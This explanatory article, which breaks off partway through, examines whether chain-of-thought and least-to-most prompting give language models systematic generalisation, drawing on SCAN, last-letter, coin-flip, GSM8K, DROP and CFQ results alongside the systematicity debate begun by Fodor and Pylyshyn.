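# Whether chain-of-thought and least-to-most prompting give language models systematic generalisation

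## The two prompting methods and the meaning of systematic generalisation

Chain-of-thought prompting and least-to-most prompting get a language model to write out steps on the way to an answer. Researchers at Google introduced both in 2022. The methods raised scores on arithmetic and symbol puzzles, and let models solve some problems longer than any of the worked examples in the prompt. Some researchers take this as evidence that the model applies a general procedure. Others think it matches new problems to familiar patterns. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can generalise by rule, and researchers in the present dispute take their vocabulary and favourite test from that argument.

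### Prompts and exemplars

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A prompt is the input that a person or program gives the model, and the model's response continues that input. The prompt may contain an instruction, a question, or a few solved examples of the task followed by an unsolved one. *The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues, 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, calls the solved examples exemplars.

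Exemplars came into wide use with OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights (the numbers adjusted during training). In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) typically put between 10 and 100 exemplars in the prompt, added a new case and had the model continue the text. They also tried a single exemplar, and an instruction with no exemplars. The weights stayed fixed. Earlier practice had been to retrain a model on thousands of examples for each new task, so it was striking that a page of text could partly replace this retraining. Brown and colleagues called the ability in-context learning.

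A model that solves a task from examples in its prompt may not be learning. Brown and colleagues chose terms that leave open whether the model picks up a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading because the exemplars may only specify which existing skill the prompt calls for. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the plainer description "pattern completion". When a model solves a harder problem after seeing two solved examples, it may therefore have had the rule before it saw them.

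### One problem, three prompts

One task used to test both methods is to join the last letters of a list of words. For "think, machine, learning" the answer is "keg". *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used the task with people's names, and *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used the list above in its exemplars. The three prompts compared in the second paper all contain this list and its answer, but differ in the text between them.

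In direct prompting there is none. The exemplar pairs the list with "keg", and the model has to produce the letters for a new list straight away. (Both papers call this standard prompting.)

In chain-of-thought prompting, the exemplar shows the working: "think" ends in k, "machine" in e and "learning" in g, and together these letters make "keg". The model imitates this format, writing out similar working for the new list before it answers. Wei and colleagues describe each exemplar as a triple of input, chain of thought (a series of steps in ordinary language that leads to the output) and output. The term now also covers prompts that only instruct the model to work step by step.

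Least-to-most prompting has two stages, each with its own exemplars. In the first stage, an exemplar splits the list "think, machine, learning" into "think", then "think, machine", then the whole list. In the second, the exemplars show how to use one answer to get the next. The solution for "think, machine, learning" starts with "ke", the answer for "think, machine", and adds "g", the last letter of "learning", to get "keg". Zhou and colleagues point out that their two solved lists are a base case and a recursive step, the two parts of a procedure that calls itself.

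If the new list is "think, machine, learning, reasoning", the model first writes out the growing sublists. A program then gives these to the model one at a time, shortest first, and copies each answer into the next prompt. When the model reaches the full list, the prompt already contains "keg", so the model only has to add one letter to get the answer, "kegg". A program that splits up work, calls the model and carries results between calls is called a harness. Chain-of-thought prompting needs no harness here, but the model has to handle all four words in one response.

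The two methods are sometimes harder to tell apart. For mathematical word problems, Zhou and colleagues merged the two stages of least-to-most prompting into a single prompt, in which the model lists the subquestions and then answers them in order. Their exemplar asks how many apples Elsa and Anna have together if Elsa has 5 and Anna has 2 more than Elsa. The plan is to find Anna's number, then the total. They made a chain-of-thought prompt for comparison by deleting only the plan, so least-to-most prompting here is a chain of thought that starts with a plan.

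Zhou and colleagues took the name "least-to-most prompting" from educational psychology, where it means giving a student a graded series of hints. They devised the method because chain-of-thought prompting often did badly on problems harder than the examples in the prompt. Their method did much better on long lists of words, but what that shows about generalisation depends on how the term is defined.

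### Systematicity

The strictest standard comes from Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), which argues against the idea that the mind is, at the psychological level, a neural network. They say that human language is systematic, meaning that the ability to understand some sentences is "intrinsically connected" to the ability to understand certain others. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They contrast native speakers with someone who learned a language from an enormous phrase book. Unlike any native speaker, that person could know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

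Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. Someone who knows the words and the pattern (noun phrase, verb, noun phrase) can understand every sentence that fits the pattern, without learning each one separately. They argued that thoughts must have parts too, because thought shows the same symmetry, and that the neural networks of the day had no structured representations of this sort.

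According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor's side came to accept that one can train a network to be systematic, but objected that one can just as well train it to recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", so any systematicity is a lucky accident. Critics replied that a symbolic architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity either, because a program can have the same gap if its author writes the wrong rules.

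The debate produced a scale of difficulty. Hadley (1994) distinguished the ability to handle new sequences of familiar words from "strong systematicity", which requires a network to handle "Mary loves John" even if "Mary" was never the subject of a sentence in training. A still higher level also requires the network to get the meaning right.

Machine-learning researchers have turned these ideas into tests. They call a task's basic operations or word meanings its primitives. Compositional generalisation is success on new combinations of familiar primitives. Systematic generalisation is stricter, because the success must extend to everything a rule covers, not only to cases near the training data. For example, a person who knows "brown dog" and "black cat" understands "brown cat" and every other pairing of a known colour with a known animal.

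### Length and held-out accuracy

Researchers ordinarily test a neural network on a random part of the data that they set aside before training. The network's score on that part is its held-out accuracy. The test cases are new, but they come from the same mixture as the training cases. A problem is out of distribution when it differs from the training data or the exemplars in some stated respect, such as length, combination or wording. For example, Wei and colleagues gave exemplars with two-word names and tested on names of three and four words, so the tests were out of distribution relative to the exemplars in number of steps. This doesn't establish whether they were also out of distribution relative to the model's training text.

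Length generalisation, which linguists call productivity, is the ability to solve problems with more steps than any in training or in the exemplars. It is easily confused with systematicity, since both depend on recombining known parts. In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) built separate tests for the two. They made an artificial language of string edits, in which "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means exchange the first and last letters of F G H, write I J twice, and join the results, which gives H G F I J I J. For the systematicity test, they removed four pairs of functions from the training data, such as "swap" directly followed by "repeat", but kept each function in other combinations. For the length test, they trained on shorter sequences and tested on longer ones. They trained three kinds of network from scratch, including the transformer, the design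 behind today's language models.

| Network | Held-out accuracy | New pairs of functions | Longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Convolutional | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Transformer | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.50 |

Each network did well on the ordinary test, worse on new pairs and worst on longer sequences. Hupkes and colleagues offer the figures to illustrate their tests and did not tune the networks, so the ranking of designs deserves little weight. The drop in each network's score across the tests is more useful. One network scored 0.92 on held-out data but failed on half of the longer sequences.

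Length can also be a misleading guide to systematicity. Baroni, in *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), notes that productivity does not by itself entail systematic rules. Systematicity also does not have to involve length. Qi, Ye and Bian (2026), in *What Do Current Systematic Generalization Tasks Miss?*, trained small transformers to find the moves that turn one six-by-six board of digits into another. Their largest model solved 79.6% of ordinary held-out puzzles but only 55.3% of a set with many interacting moves, such as moves that partly cancel each other. The gap remained on puzzles whose solutions were no longer than those in training.

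### SCAN

The best-known test of systematic generalisation, SCAN, predates both prompting methods. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced it as a set of 20,910 commands in a tiny fragment of English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 different words, and the sequences use 6 different actions. "Look thrice after jump" means JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK, because "after" reverses the order. "Jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. Commands have at most nine words, but some require 48 actions.

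They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were then the leading tool for machine translation, on different splits of the data. When trained on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Training on just 4% of the commands was enough for about 93% accuracy.

The results were different on the length split, where the training set held every command that needs up to 22 actions and the test set held those that need 24 to 48. Every word in the test commands occurs in training. The best network reached 20.8% accuracy, and the few correct answers from the overall best design were almost all among the shortest test sequences. Giving the networks the correct output length raised the best accuracy, but only to 60.2%.

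Another split comes close to testing Hadley's strong systematicity. The networks were trained on "jump" alone, together with the full range of commands for walking, running and looking, and were then tested on commands such as "jump twice". The best score was 1.2%. The same experiment with "turn left" gave 90.3%, because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", so training already included it in combination. When Lake and Baroni added 8 combined "jump" commands to the training data, accuracy on the others rose to 38.3%, and with 32 it reached 88.4%. The networks could generalise, but by degrees and with many combined examples, whereas someone who understands "twice" needs none.

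It was hard to blame the data for these failures, because the rules are few, the training set illustrates all of them, and a person would find the task trivial. This simplicity made SCAN attractive as a test, as did automatic scoring and the large gap between 99.8% and 20.8%. Loula, Baroni and Lake confirmed the finding with new splits in *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), although *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) was already questioning whether SCAN necessarily tests strong generalisation. By 2022, programs with built-in symbolic parts could solve the length split, and Zhou and colleagues called SCAN probably the most popular benchmark in the field. They achieved a near-perfect score on that split using a general language model with a handful of exemplars and no training for the task, so their result looked like an answer to an old challenge.

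### Four claims inside "real generalisation"

People who say that a prompted model "really" generalises may be making any of four claims.

1. The problems lie beyond what the model has already met, in training as well as in the prompt.
2. The model finds the right combination of steps; the prompt or the harness does not supply it.
3. The model applies a procedure that holds across the whole range of the rule.
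4. The written steps do the work of producing the answer.

Lake and Baroni could easily establish that a test command was new, because they knew every command in their training set. This is much harder to establish for a language model. Brown and colleagues had to search GPT-3's training text for test questions, because such material is often on the web. A twelve-word list is longer than a three-word exemplar, but the training text may still have contained lists that long.

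In least-to-most prompting, a person writes the exemplars that show how to split a problem, and a harness feeds the pieces back to the model in order. Zhou and colleagues also intended their SCAN exemplars to cover the full meaning of the commands. A model could therefore be reliable at each small step, even on lists longer than any it had seen, and still not deserve credit for combining the steps, because someone else supplied the plan.

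The claim about procedure is difficult to test because different procedures can produce the same answers. *From Frege to ChatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a toy language from the philosopher Gareth Evans, in which ten names and ten predicates form a hundred sentences. One speaker knows the twenty words and the rule for joining them, while another has memorised the meaning of each sentence separately. Their answers on these hundred sentences are identical. If a new name is then introduced in a single sentence, only the speaker who knows the rule can understand it with the other nine predicates. A network can also handle new combinations with high accuracy without applying one rule throughout. One of Lake and Baroni's "turn left" networks got about 90% correct without help from a harness, but it handled "jump right and turn left twice" and failed on "jump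 right and turn left".

A model may need the written steps to reach its answer, or it may be able to reach the same answer without them. It could follow a general procedure inside the network and write steps that play no part in that procedure. It could also depend on every step it writes while reproducing a solution from its training text, in which case the problem is not new to it. Wei and colleagues left open whether a network that writes a chain of thought is "reasoning".

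## How the two methods do on problems harder than their examples

One way to test whether a model can go beyond its examples is to put short problems in the prompt and then set it longer ones. Wei and colleagues did this in 2022 with chain-of-thought prompting on two toy tasks. Later that year, Zhou and colleagues tested least-to-most prompting on longer lists of words, on SCAN and on questions involving numbers. The models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The differences in scores between prompts are more useful, because they compare the same model on the same problems.

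### Last letters and coin flips

For the last-letter task, Wei and colleagues made up names by pairing common first and last names at random, and joined several together to get names of three and four words. They chose last letters because first letters were too easy, as GPT-3 had joined those correctly for nine out of ten common names without writing any steps.

In the second task, a coin starts heads up and each person in a short story either flips it or leaves it alone. The model has to say whether the coin is still heads up, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The chain of thought in the exemplars names the people who flipped the coin, counts the flips, and reasons that an odd number leaves it tails up, rather than following the coin from person to person.

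The exemplars for both tasks had two steps (two words or two people), and the test problems had two, three or four. The table shows Wei and colleagues' results for chain-of-thought prompting, as the percentage of correct answers. UL2, LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models, and size is the number of weights.

| Model and size | Names: 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | Coin: 2 people | 3 people | 4 people |
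|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UL2, 20 billion | 18.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.2 | 50.4 |
| LaMDA, 420 million | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.6 | 50.5 | 49.1 |
| LaMDA, 2 billion | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.3 | 48.7 | 50.2 |
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 11.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 55.5 | 49.6 | 50.6 |
| LaMDA, 68 billion | 52.0 | 0.8 | 2.5 | 83.2 | 69.1 | 59.6 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 77.5 | 34.4 | 13.5 | 99.6 | 91.0 | 74.5 |
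| PaLM, 8 billion | 18.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 74.4 | 57.1 | 51.8 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 85.0 | 59.6 | 13.4 | 96.8 | 91.0 | 72.4 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 99.4 | 94.8 | 63.0 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 90.2 |

With direct prompting, no model got more than 7.6% of the two-word names right, and the best score on longer names was 0.2%. The largest PaLM model, also prompted directly, scored 98.1% on coin flips with two people but only 49.3% with three, which is no better than guessing. Two people can flip or not flip a coin in only four ways, so a model could solve the two-person problems by matching each pattern to its answer, but those patterns don't cover problems with three people.

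With written steps, the same PaLM model got 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompting helps large enough models generalise to longer problems, which is hard to dispute because direct prompting scored near zero. But the longest problems had only two more steps than the exemplars, and accuracy was already 36 points lower on four-word names than on two-word names. Each extra word only requires repeating the same step, so one wouldn't expect a reliable general procedure to lose this much accuracy.

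A model that loses track of the coin can still guess correctly half the time, so its score is higher than the share of problems in which it tracked the coin. A model that tracked the coin in half of the problems and guessed in the rest would score 75%. On problems with four people, LaMDA 137B and PaLM 62B scored slightly less than that. Later researchers extended both tasks to many more steps.

Larger models did much better. Small models failed even on the two-step problems, which Wei and colleagues regard as easy because the exemplars already contain the complete solution and the model only has to repeat it with new names. Wei and colleagues put the threshold for success at about 100 billion weights, but their results improve more gradually with size, and PaLM 62B got 85.0% of the two-word names right. The divide was sharper on four-word names, where only the largest model scored above 14%.

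They also tested two simpler explanations of the gain, using LaMDA 137B and two-step problems. The first was that writing more text gives a model more computation before it answers. When the model wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, its accuracy on names was 7.2%, compared with 5.8% for direct prompting and 77.5% for real steps. The second was that the exemplars merely help the model draw on relevant knowledge. When the model wrote the steps after the answer, its accuracy on names fell to zero. On coin flips, both variants scored about 50%, compared with 99.6% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. For these tasks, then, the model needed to write relevant steps before its answer.

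The wording of the steps mattered too. Three co-authors each wrote chains of thought for the same exemplars, and LaMDA 137B scored 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4% on two-person coin flips with the three versions. In a preliminary trial on reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that worked perfectly. So a model's failure with one prompt is weak evidence that it can't do the task.

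### Lists of up to twelve words

Zhou and colleagues extended the last-letter task to lists of 4 to 12 words. For each length, they made 500 lists by drawing at random from 9,694 common English words. Their main model was code-davinci-002, a member of OpenAI's GPT-3 family.

The first stage of least-to-most prompting is splitting the list into smaller ones. A related OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, did this without error for lists of up to twelve words, although the lists in its examples had only two or three.

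In the second stage, the harness passed each answer to the next call. For "worm, jackson, widow, car", the model got "mn" from the first two words, then extended it to "mnw" and then to "mnwr".

In the main comparison, the chain-of-thought exemplars and the second-stage least-to-most exemplars solve the same two lists, "think, machine" and "think, machine, learning". They differ only in that the chain-of-thought version works out the longer list from scratch, while the least-to-most version builds on the answer to the shorter one and so shows a base case and a recursive step.

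Because the two lists overlap, they are not the best choice for chain-of-thought prompting, which benefits from more varied examples. Zhou and colleagues therefore also tried it with unrelated lists and with more exemplars. These are the percentages of correct answers from code-davinci-002:

| Prompt | Solved exemplars | 4 words | 6 words | 8 words | 10 words | 12 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
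| Direct | 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Chain-of-thought, overlapping lists | 2 | 84.2 | 69.2 | 50.2 | 39.8 | 31.8 |
| Chain-of-thought, unrelated lists | 2 | 89.4 | 75.0 | 51.8 | 39.8 | 33.6 |
| Chain-of-thought, unrelated lists | 4 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 53.4 | 44.0 | 37.4 |
| Chain-of-thought, unrelated lists | 8 | 91.0 | 79.8 | 56.8 | 46.8 | 38.4 |
| Least-to-most | 2 | 94.0 | 88.4 | 83.0 | 76.4 | 74.0 |
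| Least-to-most | 4 | 96.0 | 92.0 | 84.6 | 80.2 | 76.6 |

The advantage of least-to-most prompting over chain-of-thought prompting grew from about 10 percentage points on four-word lists to 42 on twelve-word lists. More exemplars didn't close the gap. With eight exemplars, chain-of-thought prompting reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists, although its prompt was more than four times as long as the two-exemplar least-to-most prompt. Extra exemplars made no difference to direct prompting.

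Zhou and colleagues print five failures of chain-of-thought prompting, one for each length in the table. In all five, the model goes through every word in order and names each last letter correctly, but makes a mistake when it joins the letters. For "pattern, vote, afterwards, solemn", it lists n, e, s and n, then joins them as "ness" instead of "nesn". The five examples are not a random sample, but in them the model extends the pattern of steps correctly, even to twelve words.

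Least-to-most prompting makes the joining easier. Each call after the first adds a single letter to an existing string, so a twelve-word list needs eleven short joins instead of one long one. Most of the remaining errors still occur in joining. In 19 of 20 randomly chosen failures on twelve-word lists, with the two-exemplar prompt, the model dropped or added a letter at this step. On one four-word list, for instance, it joined "dte" and "w" as "dte". Some of the gain on this task may therefore come from simpler spelling rather than from the model being better at handling long lists.

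In 7 of 20 failures on four-word lists, the model made another kind of error, using the recursive step where it needed the base case. Given "upper, unexpectedly", it wrote that "upper" gives "er", as if an earlier answer existed, and then added "y" to get "ery" instead of "ry". These errors disappeared from the samples when the prompt had four examples, which suggests that two examples had not made clear when to use each step.

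Least-to-most prompting also failed on long lists when the model was too weak. With four exemplars, the older code-davinci-001 scored 19.6% on four-word lists and 0.1% on twelve-word lists, compared with 13.0% and zero for chain-of-thought prompting. On a smaller sample of 100 lists, text-davinci-002 scored 66.0% on twelve-word lists with least-to-most prompting and 14.0% with chain-of-thought prompting. Errors accumulate over a long list, so a model has to be fairly reliable at each small step to gain much from building on its earlier answers.

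### A SCAN command in two stages

SCAN commands have more structure than a list of words because they nest inside one another. Zhou and colleagues wrote 8 exemplars that show how to split a command and 14 that show how to translate one into actions. One of the test commands was "jump around left thrice and walk opposite right".

In the first stage, the model splits this command at "and". It then breaks the first half into increasingly long phrases, "jump left", "jump around left" and "jump around left thrice", and leaves "walk opposite right" whole. In the second stage, the harness gives the model these pieces one by one, then the full command, and keeps each answer in the prompt.

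| Piece | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| jump left | puts a left turn before a jump | TURN_LEFT + JUMP |
| jump around left | repeats the previous answer four times | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 |
| jump around left thrice | repeats that answer three times | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 * 3 |
| walk opposite right | puts two right turns before a walk | TURN_RIGHT * 2 + WALK |
| the full command | joins the answers for the two halves | (TURN_LEFT + JUMP) * 4 * 3 + TURN_RIGHT * 2 + WALK |

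The final answer stands for 27 actions, so the command belongs to the test set of the length split, where every command needs at least 24. The asterisks are Python notation, which Zhou and colleagues used to fit the prompts into the models' limited input. A script then wrote out the full sequence. This shorthand makes the task easier in one respect than it was for Lake and Baroni's networks, which had to produce every action themselves. But all three prompting methods used it, so it can't explain the differences between them. In a separate test, language models given a few examples expanded the shorthand with 99.7% accuracy.

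In the transcript for this command, one exemplar mistakenly explains "walk around left" as repeating the output of "walk around left" four times, instead of the output of "walk left". The model made the same mistake with "jump around left" but still wrote the right answer. It was evidently copying the exemplar's phrasing closely, and its answer did not depend on that phrase being correct.

### Results on SCAN

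For chain-of-thought prompting, Zhou and colleagues used the same 14 translation exemplars, working included, but asked for the whole command at once. For direct prompting they removed the working. The percentages of correct answers on the length split were:

| Prompt | code-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | code-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.4 | 6.0 | 16.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.2 |
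| Least-to-most | 60.7 | 76.0 | 99.7 |

The figures for text-davinci-002 come from a random sample of 100 commands. With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 did equally well on the other splits and on the full dataset. It received 22 exemplars in all, whereas the earlier symbolic systems trained on thousands of SCAN commands.

On SCAN, writing out steps without decomposing the problem did not improve accuracy. The best model solved about one command in six with either direct or chain-of-thought prompting, and the two weaker models did slightly worse with chain-of-thought. On the last-letter task, by contrast, written steps alone raised accuracy on four-word lists from zero to 84.2%.

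The failed chains of thought suggest why. For "run around left thrice and run left twice", code-davinci-002 correctly split the command at "and", as its exemplars had shown. It then translated "run around left thrice" in a single step and produced three repetitions of turning and running instead of twelve, applying "thrice" but not "around". For "walk and walk around left thrice", it kept the four repetitions for "around" but dropped "thrice". It got both words right in a single step with other commands, so it could unfold two nested words at once, but not reliably. Least-to-most prompting never requires this.

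None of the 14 translation exemplars applies "twice" or "thrice" to a phrase containing "around", but one of the decomposition exemplars splits "look around right thrice" into its layers. Least-to-most prompting therefore gave the model both a separate call for each piece and a human-written example of how to take apart the construction it found hardest. Zhou and colleagues tried only one chain-of-thought prompt on SCAN. Prompt wording mattered a lot in Wei and colleagues' coin-flip task, so a chain-of-thought prompt that showed the layers might have scored well above 16.2%.

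### The thirteen errors

With least-to-most prompting, code-davinci-002 failed on only 13 commands in the test set for the length split. Zhou and colleagues examined all 13 and found that the model had broken each command into pieces correctly but made mistakes in translating or joining the pieces.

In six cases the model misapplied "twice" or "thrice" to an expression with "around". For example, it correctly translated "run around right" as four repetitions, but translated "run around right thrice" as nine repetitions instead of twelve. In the other seven cases it treated "after" as "and". Given "walk around left thrice after walk twice", it translated both halves correctly but kept them in the order they were written, so the actions for "walk twice" came last instead of first.

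These errors look like occasional lapses in a step that the model usually performs well. The model reversed the order correctly in all the other commands with "after", which a system with no rule for that word wouldn't do. But a program with the rule built in would get them all right.

The weaker models made a wider range of mistakes. In a sample of 20 failures by code-davinci-001, seven involved a bad split of the command, such as going straight from "run left" to "run around left twice", and four involved an error in copying an earlier result. The other model, text-davinci-002, almost always split commands correctly, but it had trouble with "twice" and "thrice" in 16 of 20 failures. In one case it produced LOOK_LEFT, an action that doesn't exist in SCAN. So models can fail at decomposition even in a language as small as SCAN, though code-davinci-002 made no errors at that step.

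### Word problems and reading questions

Unlike SCAN commands, mathematical word problems have no wording that marks where to split them. The usual test in 2022 was GSM8K, a collection of school-level problems that take several steps. Wei and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting with eight exemplars and raised the accuracy of PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of code-davinci-002 from 19.7% to 63.1%. The gains depended on the number of steps. On a set of one-step problems from another collection, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with or without chain-of-thought prompting, while on a set that needed several operations, the method raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

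Wei and colleagues also read 100 chains of thought that LaMDA 137B wrote for GSM8K. Of the 50 that led to a right answer, at least 48 had sound logic and arithmetic. Of the 50 that led to a wrong one, 46% were nearly correct, with a slip in calculation or a missing step, and 54% showed serious misunderstanding or incoherence. More reliable execution would have fixed the nearly correct chains, but not those where the model had misunderstood the problem.

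Zhou and colleagues tested whether a single two-step example, the problem about Elsa's and Anna's apples, would generalise to GSM8K problems that take more steps. Both methods used a single prompt, and the least-to-most version differed only in listing the subquestions first. The table gives the percentage of problems that code-davinci-002 answered correctly, by the number of steps in the expected solution.

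| Prompt | All problems | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 60.87 | 76.68 | 67.29 | 59.39 | 39.07 |
| Least-to-most | 62.39 | 74.53 | 68.91 | 59.73 | 45.23 |

Overall, the plan raised accuracy by a point and a half. It made results slightly worse on two-step problems and made almost no difference on four-step problems. The only clear gain, about 6 points, came on problems with five or more steps, and the model still failed on more than half of those. Both methods carried over to problems longer than the exemplar, since direct prompting scored just 17.06% overall. But accuracy fell with each added step, and neither method came close to the near-perfect score on SCAN. Zhou and colleagues thought that using two separate prompts, one for splitting problems and one for solving them, could improve the result.

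The advantage was larger on DROP, a set of questions about short passages of text. Zhou and colleagues used only the questions with numerical answers, and reported results for passages about American football separately.

| Prompt | DROP, football | DROP, other passages |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 62.73 | 58.78 |
| Chain-of-thought | 59.56 | 74.77 |
| Least-to-most | 73.42 | 82.45 |

On the football passages, chain-of-thought prompting again failed to help, lowering the score by about 3 points, while least-to-most prompting raised it by more than 10. Zhou and colleagues suggest that least-to-most prompting did well on DROP because most of its questions are trivial to split into subproblems.

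The same explanation fits the small gain on GSM8K, where much of the difficulty is finding the right subquestions. When Zhou and colleagues wrote the decomposition by hand, the model could solve almost every GSM8K problem on which least-to-most prompting had failed. It could carry out the steps but could not always work out which ones to take. They add that someone who knows how to break a hard problem into easier ones has in effect already solved it.

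A decomposition prompt also tends to work only for the kind of problem it shows. The apples example doesn't teach a model to break down a question such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which depends on when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared. Zhou and colleagues say that such questions need a new prompt. They attribute their exceptional results on last letters and SCAN to those tasks being relatively easy to split.

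## What the examples and the surrounding program contribute

The 99.7% on SCAN is the score of code-davinci-002 used with two sets of exemplars and a program, so it does not show how much of the combining the model did. Listing what people supplied can narrow this down, as can experiments in which researchers removed or replaced one part.

### What people supplied for SCAN

The 14 translation exemplars contain all 13 of SCAN's words and show what each one does. The exemplar for "turn around left" gives four left turns, and the one for "walk after run" puts the run first. Lake and Baroni's networks had to learn these meanings from thousands of commands, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave their model all of them on a page. But the longest answer in the exemplars, for "walk around left", has only 8 actions, while the test commands need at least 24.

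The eight splitting exemplars show the model how to split a command, first at "and" or "after", then by removing "twice" or "thrice", and then by removing "around". They leave phrases with "opposite" whole. SCAN's grammar has little else to split, since a command has at most two halves, each with at most one direction phrase and one repetition. One of the eight commands, "look around right thrice and walk", needs 25 actions, which places it in the test set of the length split. This exemplar shows the model how to split a command of test length, though it doesn't give the answer.

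Because the loop feeds the pieces back to the model, each call requires only one operation, on answers already in the prompt. The Python shorthand also means the model doesn't have to keep count of repetitions, which was part of the difficulty for Lake and Baroni's networks.

There is a good case that the model still contributes something of its own. None of the material contains the answer to a test command, and the model had to split thousands of commands itself. In every example with two halves, at least one half stays whole, yet the model split both halves of "walk around left thrice after walk around right twice" into three layers each. The loop contains no information about SCAN and passes on the model's splits, good or bad, as it did with the older code-davinci-001.

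The script that expands the shorthand matters least, since the model could do this itself with 99.7% accuracy after seeing six examples, and accuracy on the whole task would still be above 99%. But the examples do help the model count by having it number each copy as it writes it ("1 RUN 2 RUN 3 RUN"), and these numbers have to be removed afterwards.

So the model applied the splitting recipe to new commands, including some more complex than any in the exemplars. We can't tell whether it could have found the recipe itself, because the exemplars show nearly every kind of split that SCAN requires. One could test this by leaving "around" out of the splitting exemplars, or by putting the splitting exemplars into a chain-of-thought prompt and dropping the loop. Zhou and colleagues report neither experiment for SCAN.

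### A language too large for one prompt

Several of the same researchers soon tried the method on harder tests. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) used two collections of English sentences that a system has to translate into a formal notation.

The first, CFQ, contains questions about films and the people who make them, and the system has to turn each one into a database query. One question asks for a film editor who was influenced by both the editor of M1 and a cinematographer who wrote the films M3, M4 and M5. (The codes stand in for names.) CFQ's training and test questions use the same words and grammatical rules but combine them as differently as possible. The second collection, COGS, has sentences with nested phrases and clauses, such as one about "the donut beside the bed in the car in the garden". The nesting can go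 up to 12 levels deep.

Least-to-most prompting as used on SCAN doesn't work on CFQ and COGS. SCAN commands can be split using a fixed order of precedence among their words, like plus and times in arithmetic, but splitting an ordinary English sentence requires grammatical analysis. The vocabulary is also too large for a prompt. CFQ has more than 50 types and relations, whose names the model can't be expected to guess, and COGS has hundreds of verbs. The translation of a phrase can also depend on its context. In CFQ, "a art director" sometimes refers to a person's profession and sometimes means that the person art-directed a particular film, so the model can't translate the phrase separately and insert the result.

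Drozdov and colleagues addressed this with a more elaborate method, dynamic least-to-most prompting, which begins by having the model analyse the grammar of the question in five steps. The model first brackets the noun phrases. Placeholders then replace them, which turns the question about the film editor into "Which N1 was influenced by N2 that wrote N3 and influenced by N4". In further calls, the model brackets the subclauses and verb phrases, labels the parts of speech and reduces the verbs to their basic forms. A few lines of Python assemble the results into a tree. Each step has its own prompt, and the one for noun phrases alone contains almost 30 solved examples.

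Next, a program chooses examples to suit the question. For CFQ, it draws on 1,000 randomly chosen training questions for which it has similar trees. It looks first for questions with the same sentence pattern as the new one and then, for each word in the new question, for questions that contain that word, preferably in a similar position. It selects between 4 and 35 examples, depending on the new question's complexity. These follow 12 fixed examples that show how to translate very simple questions, with the reasoning written out.

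Finally, the model answers a series of increasingly long questions. The first is "Which film editor was influenced by a cinematographer", and the program then adds the films that the cinematographer wrote, one at a time. Every question is a complete sentence, which avoids the problem of context. The program also inserts remarks, such as "Extend the answer above" followed by the new words, so that the model connects each question to the previous answer.

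With all this in place, code-davinci-002 averaged 95.0% on the three test splits of CFQ. The best earlier system, which had an architecture designed for learning grammar, had reached 90.9% after training on all roughly 96,000 training questions. T5-3B, a general language model with 3 billion weights, had reached 49.5% after training on the same data.

For COGS, the program used 28 fixed exemplars and added one to three more from a pool of 89 that Drozdov and colleagues had chosen by hand to cover the different kinds of verb. The model scored 99.2%, close to the best specialised system's 99.5%. Without a script that added missing closing brackets at the end of an answer, it scored 97.8%.

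Drozdov and colleagues also helped the model by replacing the database's long codes for CFQ's relations with readable names, and by ignoring harmless differences between queries, such as the order of the statements, in scoring. They found that these changes moved the scores of a small trained model by only one or two points. But readable names probably matter more for a model that relies on its knowledge of English than for one that can learn the codes from 96,000 examples.

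### Taking the CFQ method apart

Drozdov and colleagues tested what each part of the method added. They started with a version that chose examples by grammar but translated the whole question at once, then added the other parts one at a time. The table shows the results on 100 validation questions and the number of errors of the two most common kinds.

| Version | Correct | Errors in types | Errors in combining lists |
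|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplars chosen by grammar | 55 | 24 | 11 |
| With brackets added to show the structure | 67 | 18 | 10 |
| With the question solved in stages | 83 | 15 | 0 |
| With the 12 simple worked examples | 99 | 0 | 0 |

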